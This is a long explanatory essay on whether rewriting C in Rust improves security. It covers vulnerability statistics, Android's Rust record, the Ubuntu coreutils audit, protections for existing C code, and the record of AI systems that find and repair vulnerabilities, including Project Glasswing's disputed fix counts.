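How much a rewrite in Rust can improve a program's security depends on what share of its vulnerabilities are memory errors. That share was 17 per cent in Stenberg's 2026 count for curl. The usual figure of about 70 per cent comes from a few companies that maintain enormous amounts of C and C++.

### Where the 70 per cent figure comes from

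Microsoft (2019) reports that memory errors cause about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities it fixes and assigns a CVE each year. Chromium's *Memory safety* gives the same figure for Chrome, based on 912 bugs since 2015 that the team rated high or critical and that affected the browser's stable version. Half of the memory errors in Chrome were use-after-free bugs.

Both figures describe flaws that people found in one company's products. They are weak evidence about smaller C programs such as curl, and no evidence about software in other languages. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranks flaws across all kinds of software, and the top two, cross-site scripting and SQL injection, are ways of attacking websites that don't involve memory errors.

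Attackers are known to use only a minority of vulnerabilities, as Miller (2020) showed for Microsoft's CVEs from 2006 to 2019. Among the flaws they do use, the share that are memory errors varies widely by source. Google (2024) estimates that 75 per cent of the CVEs used in zero-day exploits are memory errors, but the share is much lower in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* covers 182 entries in that catalogue, published between June 2024 and June 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* lists command injection, where an attacker tricks a program into running an operating-system command, as the most common type, with 20 entries. Use-after-free had 14, writing outside a buffer had 12, and missing authentication had 11.

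The two memory errors add up to 26 of 182, or 14 per cent. MITRE splits memory errors into several types, and a third came ninth on the list, so the full share is higher. It is still probably far below 75 per cent.

The two sources probably differ because they cover different targets. Zero-days are rare and valuable. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 that attackers used in 2025. A spy who wants to break into one person's up-to-date phone may well need a memory error, while a criminal who wants to enter a company's network can often use a web application that fails to require a password. Rewriting C would therefore do more against the first kind of attack than the second.

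### Android's record

Google has the longest public record of moving a large product towards memory-safe languages. Around 2019, the Android team began writing more of its new code in Rust, Java and Kotlin, and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Google (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

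The number of memory errors in Android fell along with their share of all flaws, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024, a drop of 84 per cent. Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages then. Google was also making its C and C++ code safer during these years, so the drop was not all due to Rust.

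Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million.

One flaw is a very small sample, and researchers have had much longer to search the C and C++ code. But chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Finding one flaw is consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with an underlying average of up to about 5.6 flaws, or 1.1 per million lines, which would still be about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

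About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as C, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that they contain far fewer because most of Rust's checks still apply inside the blocks, programmers keep them small and self-contained, and reviewers give them extra attention. Bun has a similar proportion of unsafe code, but AI agents wrote it in days, so Android's low vulnerability rate may not apply there.

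The one flaw Google found was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that reads images. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, puts inaccessible areas called guard pages around some blocks of memory. The overflow hit one of these and crashed the program, so an attacker could not have exploited it. Google fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-48530, before it reached a public release.

Android's developers also had to withdraw medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++, and Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review. These figures help explain why a company would keep choosing Rust for new code. They are weaker evidence for translating old code, because they mostly describe programs designed in Rust from the start.

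### Why flaws become rarer as code ages

Android's memory errors became rarer even though most of its old C and C++ stayed in place, and Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. As developers find and fix them, fewer remain. If the average vulnerability lasts λ years, and the chance of someone finding it stays constant, the share that remains after *t* years is

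**e^(−*t*/λ)**

Google's simulation uses an average lifetime of 2.5 years. After five years, e^(−2) or 13.5 per cent of the flaws remain, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer than new code. Google also cites a 2022 study of open-source software, whose longer lifetimes make five-year-old code only 3.4 times better. That corresponds to an average of about 4.1 years. For a program that starts with 1,000 flaws and gets no new ones, the two averages give:

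| Average lifetime | Flaws left after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 135 | 18 |
| 4.1 years | 294 | 87 |

Google sees no need to rewrite all its existing C and C++. In its simulation, a codebase doubles in size every six years and developers take ten years to move new work to memory-safe languages. Memory errors drop sharply even though the amount of unsafe code grows. Google therefore recommends investing in making Rust and C++ work together, and has given the Rust Foundation $1 million for this. If Google is right, much of the Great Refactor's $98 million might be better spent elsewhere.

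But age alone does not remove flaws from code; someone has to find and fix them. Researchers can measure the lifetimes only of flaws that have been found, so any flaws that existing tools cannot find could survive for decades without appearing in the data.

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 flaws are easy to find and last 2.5 years on average, while the other 100 are hard to find and last 50 years. After ten years, about 98 flaws remain, of which 16 are easy and 82 are hard. The formula with a single average of 2.5 years predicts 18. The program looks safe because new reports have almost stopped, but anyone with a better tool can find the 82 hard flaws.

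AI seems to be that better tool. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, fewer than one flaw in 1,000 would survive for 20 years, yet Claude Opus 4.6 found several that had gone unnoticed for decades in heavily tested code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, later helped Mozilla find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. By May 2026, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of Mythos Preview's discoveries in open-source projects as high or critical in severity. Anthropic does not give the ages of these flaws or count the memory errors separately, so the totals do not show how much worse old code is than Google's model predicts.

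New code probably contains more flaws per line, and writing it in Rust remains the cheapest improvement available. Old code has a low rate of known flaws partly because the remaining ones used to be hard to find, so old parsers that read files from untrusted sources still need rewriting or repair. So does software that nobody has examined closely, such as the program in an old pump controller, where the number of flaws may hardly have declined.

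### The audit of Ubuntu's Rust tools

A rewritten program is new code, so it can contain mistakes that the original's developers fixed long ago. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* notes that established software contains years of bug fixes and decisions about compatibility. Canonical had already run into problems when these were missing.

Ubuntu 25.10, released in October 2025, replaced most of GNU coreutils with a Rust version called uutils. The original, written in C and about 40 years old, provides basic commands such as `cp`, which copies files, and `rm`, which deletes them. Volunteers began uutils in 2013, long before AI could have translated the code. Canonical paid the security firm Zellic to examine the new tools, and Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues from two rounds of work between December 2025 and March 2026. Forty-four became CVEs. *Security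 audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that Zellic rated seven of its 73 findings critical and 11 high in the first round, which covered the most sensitive tools.

None of the 44 was a memory error, as corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* points out. About a dozen were race conditions, which an attacker exploits by acting between two steps of a program. The `install` command, for example, contained code much like this:

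```rust
fs::remove_file(to)?;
let mut dest = File::create(to)?;
```

The first line deletes the old copy of a file and the second creates a new one in the same place. Between the two, an attacker could put a symbolic link there, which redirects the program to a different file. If an administrator was running the command, it would overwrite the file the attacker had chosen, such as the one that stores users' passwords. The fix made the second line fail if anything already exists at that location. Rust's compiler can stop one part of a program from changing data that another part is using, but it can't stop other programs from changing files on the disk.

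Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, lists all 44 flaws. Many are simple differences from the GNU version:

- `kill -1` should complain that the user has not said which program to stop. The Rust version tried to stop every program the user could see.
- `comm`, which compares files, replaced any bytes that were not valid text, silently corrupting its output.
- `rm` refused to delete the current folder if the user called it `.` but deleted its contents if the user called it `./`.
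- `chroot` confines a program to one folder. The Rust version entered the folder before looking up the user's name, so an attacker who could write to that folder could plant code that ran with full control of the machine.

Differential fuzzing against the GNU tools might have exposed the faults in `kill` and `comm`, because the two versions respond differently to the same input. It would probably miss the race conditions, because both versions behave alike unless an attacker acts at the right moment.

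AI translators could introduce the same kind of fault. According to corrode, C programmers naturally open a file once and keep using it, while the most convenient functions in Rust's standard library look up the file by name each time. A translator that aims for idiomatic Rust could therefore turn safe C into code with a race condition. A line-by-line translation would more likely keep the original's protection.

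Corrode lists nine memory faults that the developers of the C tools fixed between 2021 and 2026, including one in which `split` wrote past its block of heap memory. Ubuntu's *USN-8697-1* describes another, in `uniq`. The Rust tools have a much better record on memory faults, though not a perfect one. Funk, who helps maintain the GNU tools, pointed out on Hacker News that uutils once had a memory error too. Another commenter replied that its developers had fixed it long before Canonical got involved.

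In the short term, the switch may well have made Ubuntu less secure. The number of CVEs exaggerates the problem, because a paid audit finds flaws that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and many of these can be exploited only by an attacker who already has an account on the machine. But one ordinary bug had wider consequences. It's FOSS's *Bug in Coreutils Rust Implementation Briefly Downed Ubuntu 25.10's Automatic Upgrade System* reports that the bug stopped machines from upgrading themselves, which is how most of them get security patches.

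Canonical kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in Ubuntu 26.04 because of the race conditions. In May 2026, Funk showed that three of the published flaws were still present in other tools on a fully updated machine. Later, during development of the next version, the Rust `cp` mishandled a combination of options and broke the process that builds Ubuntu's installation images, so Canonical temporarily withdrew it (Linuxiac's *Ubuntu Reverts Rust cp After It Breaks Live Image Builds*). The developers had fixed the race conditions by September, and *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils* (Holwerda, 2026) reports that the new release uses the Rust versions throughout.

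The full switch took a year, even though the software already worked, had a mature test suite and had the support of the company distributing it. People could easily take longer to place the same trust in a new AI translation of a less familiar program.

### Other faults that survive a rewrite

Unsafe blocks can still cause memory errors. In December 2025, Linux developers published CVE-2025-68260, the first CVE for Rust code in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaw was in a driver that passes messages between programs on Android. An unsafe block removed an item from a list, which was safe only if nothing else was changing the item's links at the same time. Another part of the driver could change them at that point, which corrupted the list and could crash the system.

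Safe Rust does not prevent programmers from leaving out a security check. Billions of devices use wolfSSL, an encryption library written in C. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. The attacker could then run a fake banking site that looked genuine. The exploit used a flaw, CVE-2026-5194, in how wolfSSL verified signatures. The library did not check that the digest, a short fingerprint of the signed data, was long enough to be secure. This was not a memory error, and Rust's compiler would accept code with the same omission.

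The same is true of command injection and missing authentication, which together account for 31 of the 182 exploited vulnerabilities that MITRE analysed. A compiler cannot determine which users should have access to a pump, and an attacker with a stolen password may not need a software flaw.

Memory-safe programs can still crash. Wallach cites a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. A Rust program had called `unwrap`, a function that stops the program if an expected value is missing. An attacker who wants to shut down a power station may only need to cause a crash.

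Wallach adds that attacks such as Spectre would still work even if all C and C++ code were rewritten in safe Rust. These attacks exploit the way processors predict which instructions will come next, and use tiny differences in timing to reveal secrets.

A Rust program may also depend on code that nobody has rewritten. The Australian Cyber Security Centre analysed a set of critical open-source projects and found that 55 per cent of their code was in memory-unsafe languages. It looked more closely at three projects written in memory-safe languages, and all three relied on components written in unsafe ones. Outside packages written in Rust carry risks too. A commenter on Canonical's announcement asked whether anyone had audited the outside packages that Ubuntu's new tools depend on. An Ubuntu developer described a way to identify packages with known vulnerabilities, but acknowledged that it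 does not detect new ones. A later comment counted 409 outside packages bundled with the tools' source code.

### Protecting C without rewriting it

Some protections make memory errors harder to exploit while leaving the program in C or C++. Several require new processors.

**Memory tagging** gives each block of memory one of 16 tags and puts the same tag in any pointer to that block. If a program uses a pointer whose tag does not match, the processor stops the program. When the program frees a block, the block gets a new tag, so old pointers to it no longer work. An attacker who guesses a tag at random has a one in 16 chance of being right, and a wrong guess normally crashes the program.

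Each four-bit tag covers 16 bytes, so the tags take up about 3 per cent of memory. It also means that the eight-byte buffer and the flag after it in the password check could share a tag, in which case the ninth A would go unnoticed. Compilers can prevent this by spacing the variables further apart, but someone has to recompile the program. Arm designed the technology, and Wallach notes that an enhanced version is in Apple's iPhone 17 and M5 Macs. Intel and AMD announced a similar feature, ChkTag, in October 2025.

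**CHERI** (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) replaces ordinary pointers with larger ones that also record the bounds of the memory they may access. The processor checks every access against these bounds and prevents programs from forging pointers. The pointer to the password buffer would allow access to only eight bytes, so trying to write the ninth A would stop the program. Catching use-after-free errors requires extra software that finds and disables pointers to freed memory. Programs need recompiling and sometimes small changes, and very few processors support CHERI.

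**Fil-C** is a compiler that adds memory safety to existing C programs and works on ordinary processors. It checks the limits of each block of memory and uses a garbage collector to deal with use-after-free errors. Programs can run up to about four times slower. Fil-C also requires recompiling the libraries a program uses, which is impossible if their owner will not share the source code.

**Bounds-checked C++ libraries** target one common source of overflows. C++ programmers often store data in lists from the standard library, which traditionally does not check whether a requested position exists. Newer versions can check, and Google measured an average slowdown of only 0.3 per cent when it turned the checks on across its servers. The checks do not cover plain C arrays or use-after-free errors.

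Chrome's developers have added MiraclePtr to protect against use-after-free bugs. It prevents freed memory from being reused while a protected pointer still points to it, so an attacker cannot fill that memory with their own data. Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* describes extending it to more of the code, one part at a time. Checking a single pointer takes almost no time, but a browser has millions of them and the time adds up (Google, 2021).

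**Sandboxing** limits the damage an attacker can do by exploiting a flaw. Chrome runs the code for web pages in separate processes with few permissions, so an attacker normally needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. This separation uses extra memory and time. Sandboxing helps less when the vulnerable code needs dangerous permissions to do its job. For example, a pump controller needs permission to operate the pump, so an attacker who hijacks the controller can operate it too.

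| Protection | Buffer overflows | Use-after-free | Main cost | New hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tagging | Stops most | Stops most | About 3% of memory, some speed | Yes |
| CHERI | Stops | Stops with extra software | Larger pointers, recompiling | Yes |
| Fil-C | Stops | Stops | Up to about 4 times slower | No |
| Checked C++ libraries | Stops some | No effect | About 0.3% slower at Google | No |
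| MiraclePtr | No effect | Blocks exploits where applied | Some speed and memory | No |
| Sandboxing | Limits damage | Limits damage | Extra memory and delay | No |
| Safe Rust | Stops | Stops | Translating and checking | No |

### Which protections could arrive before a rewrite

The four that need no new hardware could be ready sooner than a Rust version because they keep the original source code. Engineers still have to test the result, but they do not have to show that a new program behaves like the old one. In the invented example of a 54-month rewrite, translation and checking took 18 months. If recompiling and testing the C program took two months instead, the total would fall to 38 months, compared with 43 months if translation were twelve times faster.

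Fil-C might also be easier to adopt. Stenberg does not want to replace curl's C code, but anyone who can accept the slowdown could compile that code with Fil-C and still receive his bug fixes. For a server with spare capacity, this could be a good temporary measure while a Rust version matures, or even a permanent alternative.

Protections that need new hardware spread only as fast as people replace their devices, which could be fairly quick for phones. Apple can protect the old C and C++ code in a new iPhone without waiting for anyone to translate it. But a utility may keep the same controller for decades, and a software update cannot add memory tagging to its processor.

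The quickest options suit such controllers least. Many have small processors and must respond within a fixed time, so a program that runs four times slower, or pauses for garbage collection, may not be acceptable. Checked C++ libraries don't help programs written in C. Safe Rust is fast enough for much of this work, but it takes longer to produce and has to be installed through the same kind of update as any other new software.

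Stopping the program to block an attack also has a drawback in a controller. Tagging, CHERI and Fil-C leave the original mistake in the code, so an attacker who can trigger it may be able to shut the controller down repeatedly. Rust has the same weakness with buffer overflows, which it mostly catches while the program runs. But its compiler rejects use-after-free errors in safe code before anyone installs the program, so an attacker can't use those errors to shut the controller down.

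## AI repair of vulnerabilities, from contests to real patches

A repair corrects the faulty line of C, which memory tagging and Fil-C leave in place even when they can stop an attack. The maintainers keep the program they know and have only a few new lines to review, so a repair avoids most of the disputes over adoption that a rewrite can cause. However, someone has to find each flaw before it can be repaired.

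AI has made finding flaws much easier. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, language models found under 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Whether repair could replace rewriting depends on how fast people can correctly patch the flaws AI finds, and on whether new flaws ever stop turning up.

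### How an AI system repairs a flaw

Most AI repair systems go through roughly the same steps. The C password check that lets in anyone who types nine A's shows what each step involves:

1. Reproduce the flaw. The system builds the program with a memory checker switched on and runs the attack. The checker stops the program at the ninth A and names the line that wrote past the end of the buffer.
2. Find the cause. The checker names the line with `strcpy`, but the underlying mistake is that nothing compares the length of the input with the size of the buffer. In a larger program, that mistake could be several files away from the crash.
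3. Propose a change. A language model rewrites the affected lines.
4. Rebuild the program, to make sure it still compiles.
5. Rerun the attack and the program's own tests. If the attack still works or a test fails, the model sees the result and tries again.
6. Review the change. Another model may look at it first, but a person normally decides whether to accept it.

A correct repair might look like this:

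```c
char typed[9];

if (strlen(input) >= sizeof(typed))
    return;
strcpy(typed, input);
```

The nine-byte buffer holds the eight-character password and its terminating zero byte, and the new check rejects anything longer. If the model had added the check but left the buffer at eight bytes, the program would have rejected even the correct password. A test that logs in with the correct password would catch that mistake.

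Anthropic sells a tool of this kind, Claude Security. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, the tool explains how to reproduce each flaw and gives its confidence that the flaw is real, then drafts instructions for a patch. The customer reviews the proposed change, and Anthropic's *Claude Security* states that nothing ships without the customer's approval.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

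Suppose the model had simply enlarged the buffer to 16 bytes. Nine A's would now fit, so the attack would fail and the existing tests would pass. But an attacker could still overflow the buffer with 17 A's, because the patch would not have corrected the underlying mistake.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) measured how much the usual checks miss, using three AI repair systems and 209 flaws from 20 projects. The researchers ran the AI patches against the new tests that developers often write when they fix a flaw themselves. Over 40 per cent of the patches that had stopped the original attack and passed the older tests failed the new ones. Some of those patches may still have been secure, because a developer's test can also enforce a project convention. Even so, a system that reports success after rerunning one attack is probably overstating its results by a lot.

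Sometimes the diagnosis is wrong. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent curl's developers a report with a suggested change. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the change would have replaced correct code and created the vulnerability that the report warned about. A maintainer who knew the code could see this, but a company that applied such patches automatically might not.

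Better testing can catch some bad patches. A fuzzer can try thousands of variations on the original attack, which would quickly expose the 16-byte buffer. As with a translation, it is harder to test whether the patch has broken something users rely on.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA contest, tested whether AI could find and fix software flaws without human help. In the final, which ended in August 2025, systems built by seven teams searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. A system scored points for proving that a flaw existed and more points for a patch that removed it and kept the program working. Slow or inaccurate submissions scored less.

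DARPA reported that the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent). No single system matched those totals. In the semi-final a year earlier, the teams had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. In the final, the systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. They examined 54 million lines of code and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

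The average cost in the contest was about $152 a task. The Great Refactor's budget assumes that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, about 20 times as much, but the figures aren't directly comparable because each task was a piece of software to examine, which might yield several patches or none. The $152 also excludes the work of persuading a maintainer to accept the patch and users to install it.

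The teams published their systems as open source, but outsiders could not easily use them. *OSS-CRS* (2026) explains that each system was tied to the contest's cloud computers, which no longer exist, and presents software that lets the systems run elsewhere. The researchers adapted the winning system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, and used it to find ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight open-source projects.

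### Google's CodeMender and OpenAI's Aardvark

Google DeepMind announced its repair agent, CodeMender, in October 2025, after it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. One of those projects had 4.5 million lines of code. CodeMender uses debuggers, fuzzers and other analysis tools to trace a flaw to its cause, and a second model compares the old and new code to look for unintended changes. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project's maintainers.

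CodeMender can also change code so that a whole class of flaw becomes harmless. Google's example is libwebp, a C library that reads images. In 2023, attackers used a buffer overflow in libwebp, CVE-2023-4863, as part of an attack on iPhones that required no action from the owner. CodeMender added annotations to parts of the library that tell the compiler how long each buffer is. In a simplified form, an annotation looks like this:

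```c
void read_image(uint8_t *__counted_by(size) data, size_t size);
```

Here `__counted_by(size)` marks `size` as the length of `data`, so the compiler can add a check wherever the program might access memory past the end. Google says these checks would have made the 2023 flaw unexploitable, along with most other buffer overflows in the annotated code.

This gives part of the benefit of a rewrite without leaving C. Maintainers can add annotations to one file at a time, and the program should behave as before on valid input. But the annotations don't prevent use-after-free errors, and an attacker who triggers an overflow can still crash the program.

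OpenAI introduced a similar agent, Aardvark, in the same month and later renamed it Codex Security. It examines each new change to a program, tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated environment, and attaches a patch for a person to review. In OpenAI's own tests at launch, Aardvark found 92 per cent of the known and planted flaws in a set of programs. Ten of the flaws it had found in open-source software had received CVEs. Neither figure measures how often its patches are correct.

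### Project Glasswing's first months

The largest public record of AI-assisted repair comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not yet willing to release publicly. It wanted them to secure important software before attackers had an equally capable model, much as Pilz and colleagues had recommended. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, including some in the power and water sectors, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

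By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of critical or high severity to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Companies using Claude Security with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 2,100 are not limited to serious flaws, but Anthropic's explanation for the gap is still plausible. A company can change its own code as soon as it is satisfied with a patch, whereas an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer and go through private disclosure. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and many of the reports were recent.

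In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

### Why the counts of fixes disagree

Anthropic has a public dashboard for the flaws it finds in open-source software, and a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. They have produced two very different counts of fixes:

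| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | – |
| Early September | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 629 | 217 |

The May patch count comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities.

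VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the lower count of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, or about 0.6 per cent, and calls the result a staggering failure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this against the dashboard and found that the 217 are part of the 629. The 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic.

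The ledger probably lists the other 412 patched flaws as reported to maintainers, not as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 4,866 entries had that label. Adding the 217 marked as fixed gives 5,083, four fewer than the total number of flaws that Anthropic (2026) had reported. Anthropic withholds a flaw's details for a time so that users can install the patch, and it may not mark the flaw as fixed until it publishes them. That would explain why the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November while the dashboard gained 208.

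The 37,966 findings are also a poor basis for a success rate, because maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not been told about. They had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or 12 per cent, up from 6 per cent in May.

VulnCheck also treats the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people had found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings.

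Some of VulnCheck's criticisms are stronger. Anthropic's figure of 94.2 per cent for genuine flaws applies only to the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total. The figure also counts real bugs that maintainers do not consider worth fixing. Claude tends to overstate severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent as serious.

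Even the higher count of fixes leaves a large backlog. On 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. At the recent rate of 208 patches in about two months, clearing them would take around three and a half years, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, since some reports will be wrong or too minor to act on.

VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. That is 0.45 per cent, close to the 0.5 per cent that Bradley and Sastry assumed for the Great Refactor. But these CVEs are at most a few months old, and attackers may yet use more of them against unpatched systems.

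The dashboard excludes the vulnerabilities that Glasswing's partners find in their own software, which seem to be far more numerous. The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, while Anthropic's open-source scans produced 5,500 between April and October (Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026)). More than 33,000 of the partners' vulnerabilities were serious. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because it surveyed only some of the partners (quoted in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026)).

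These figures cover vulnerabilities found, and Anthropic did not say how many have been fixed. If the partners patch their own code as quickly as Claude Security's customers did, the open-source record greatly understates what Glasswing has achieved. But if they have backlogs too, the owners of critical software know about many serious flaws that they have not yet fixed.

### The load on maintainers

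In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026) estimates that it takes hours to days to understand each report and decide whether it describes a vulnerability. Once he and his colleagues confirm a flaw, writing the patch is usually quick.

curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in February 2026, after a flood of AI-generated reports about flaws that did not exist. The newer reports are a different problem, because they are usually correct. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejects the suggestion that he should disregard them, since that would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws. By 9 October the project had confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in a single release cycle, a record, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for October 9, 2026. Later that month, about ten new reports were arriving every day, as he wrote in the instalment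 for October 24.

The curl developers responded by handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public from 26 October. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that outsiders will help to assess reports and check fixes. He accepts that attackers will also see these flaws earlier and have slightly longer to use them. More than 90 per cent of recent reports were below high severity, so the change affects most of the work.

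Publishing a fix creates more work too. Whenever curl announces new CVEs, researchers give the fixes to their AI models and look for omissions or similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. This can improve the fixes, but attackers can run the same searches.

Anthropic is also short of reviewers. By October it had found over 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software but reviewed only about 6,000. It therefore launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the AI's findings, without human review, to maintainers who sign up. In a trial of an early version, professional testers examined 97 findings rated serious. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or duplicates, and one was invalid (Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*).

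curl's results look much worse. The scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all, and the last was the report that had the problem backwards. (VulnCheck's figure of 19 rejections out of 34 dates from before they had finished.) The two results don't necessarily conflict. The trial covered only findings rated serious, while the scanner itself had rated 44 of curl's 45 as low. curl had also recently raised its own standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

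The reports still helped curl's developers find 41 real problems. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, though more often a person had to work out the fix. Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings stay so trivial. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation is more enthusiastic, and told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were as good as human reports and sometimes better, particularly when they included a working exploit that an engineer could check at once.

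Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanner that verifies each flaw first. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. But someone has to do the verification, and Anthropic doesn't have enough people for that.

Small projects are in the hardest position. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains that the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This leaves out many of the neglected libraries that the Great Refactor was designed to help. SecurityWeek reported in August that Anthropic has also offered $35 million in credits for its models to organisations that help open-source maintainers. According to TNW (2026), the grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work, and developing designs that prevent whole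 classes of attack. But credits pay for AI, and many maintainers lack time. The Linux Foundation's Akrites may help them more, because its members contribute engineers.

### Whether software can run out of flaws

In 2014, the security researcher Dan Geer asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, every repair noticeably reduces what attackers can use, and defenders could in time remove nearly all of them. If they are dense, attackers can easily find another flaw whenever a defender fixes one. Repair could therefore substitute for rewriting only if vulnerabilities are sparse.

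How much Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox 150 improved security depends on how many vulnerabilities the browser had. If it had 300, the fixes left 29, but if it had 30,000, they left 29,729 and would barely hinder attackers. Mozilla took the optimistic view when it announced the fixes, arguing that defects are finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all.

Any program has a finite number of flaws, but defenders may not be close to finding them all. Mozilla's earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 found less than a tenth as many flaws as the later one, so Firefox would have seemed much more secure than it was to anyone judging by that search alone. Mozilla's view would have stronger support if a still better model searched the same code and found almost nothing serious.

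Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, and their method can be used on software. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* flaws, and *c* of these are the same, the total number is roughly

**(*a* × *b*) / *c***

Suppose one team finds 60 flaws and another finds 50. If 30 of those flaws were found by both teams, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. The teams have found 80 different flaws between them, so about 20 remain. If only three were found by both, the estimated total is 1,000, and about 890 remain.

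If both teams used similar AI models, the models would tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, and the large overlap would make the method underestimate the total. The many duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are therefore weak evidence that open-source software is running out of flaws.

curl offers some evidence on both sides. In May 2026, Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in it, and the developers accepted only one, of low severity. That might have suggested that curl, one of the most closely examined programs in the world, had few flaws left. Yet the October release fixed at least 24, including one of high severity, and ten days later the developers had confirmed another 13.

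On the other hand, most of the flaws people now find in curl are minor. Many reports involve strange combinations of options that no real application would use. Stenberg describes the number of possible combinations as almost infinite, so the supply of trivial flaws may be too, but serious flaws could still be sparse. Defenders do not need to fix every flaw if they can remove the ones that would let an attacker do real damage.

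They would also have to keep new flaws out. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to check software before release. If a team introduces 50 vulnerabilities a year and these checks catch 90 per cent, five still reach users. That could be manageable for a browser that updates itself, but less so for a controller that may run the same version for years.

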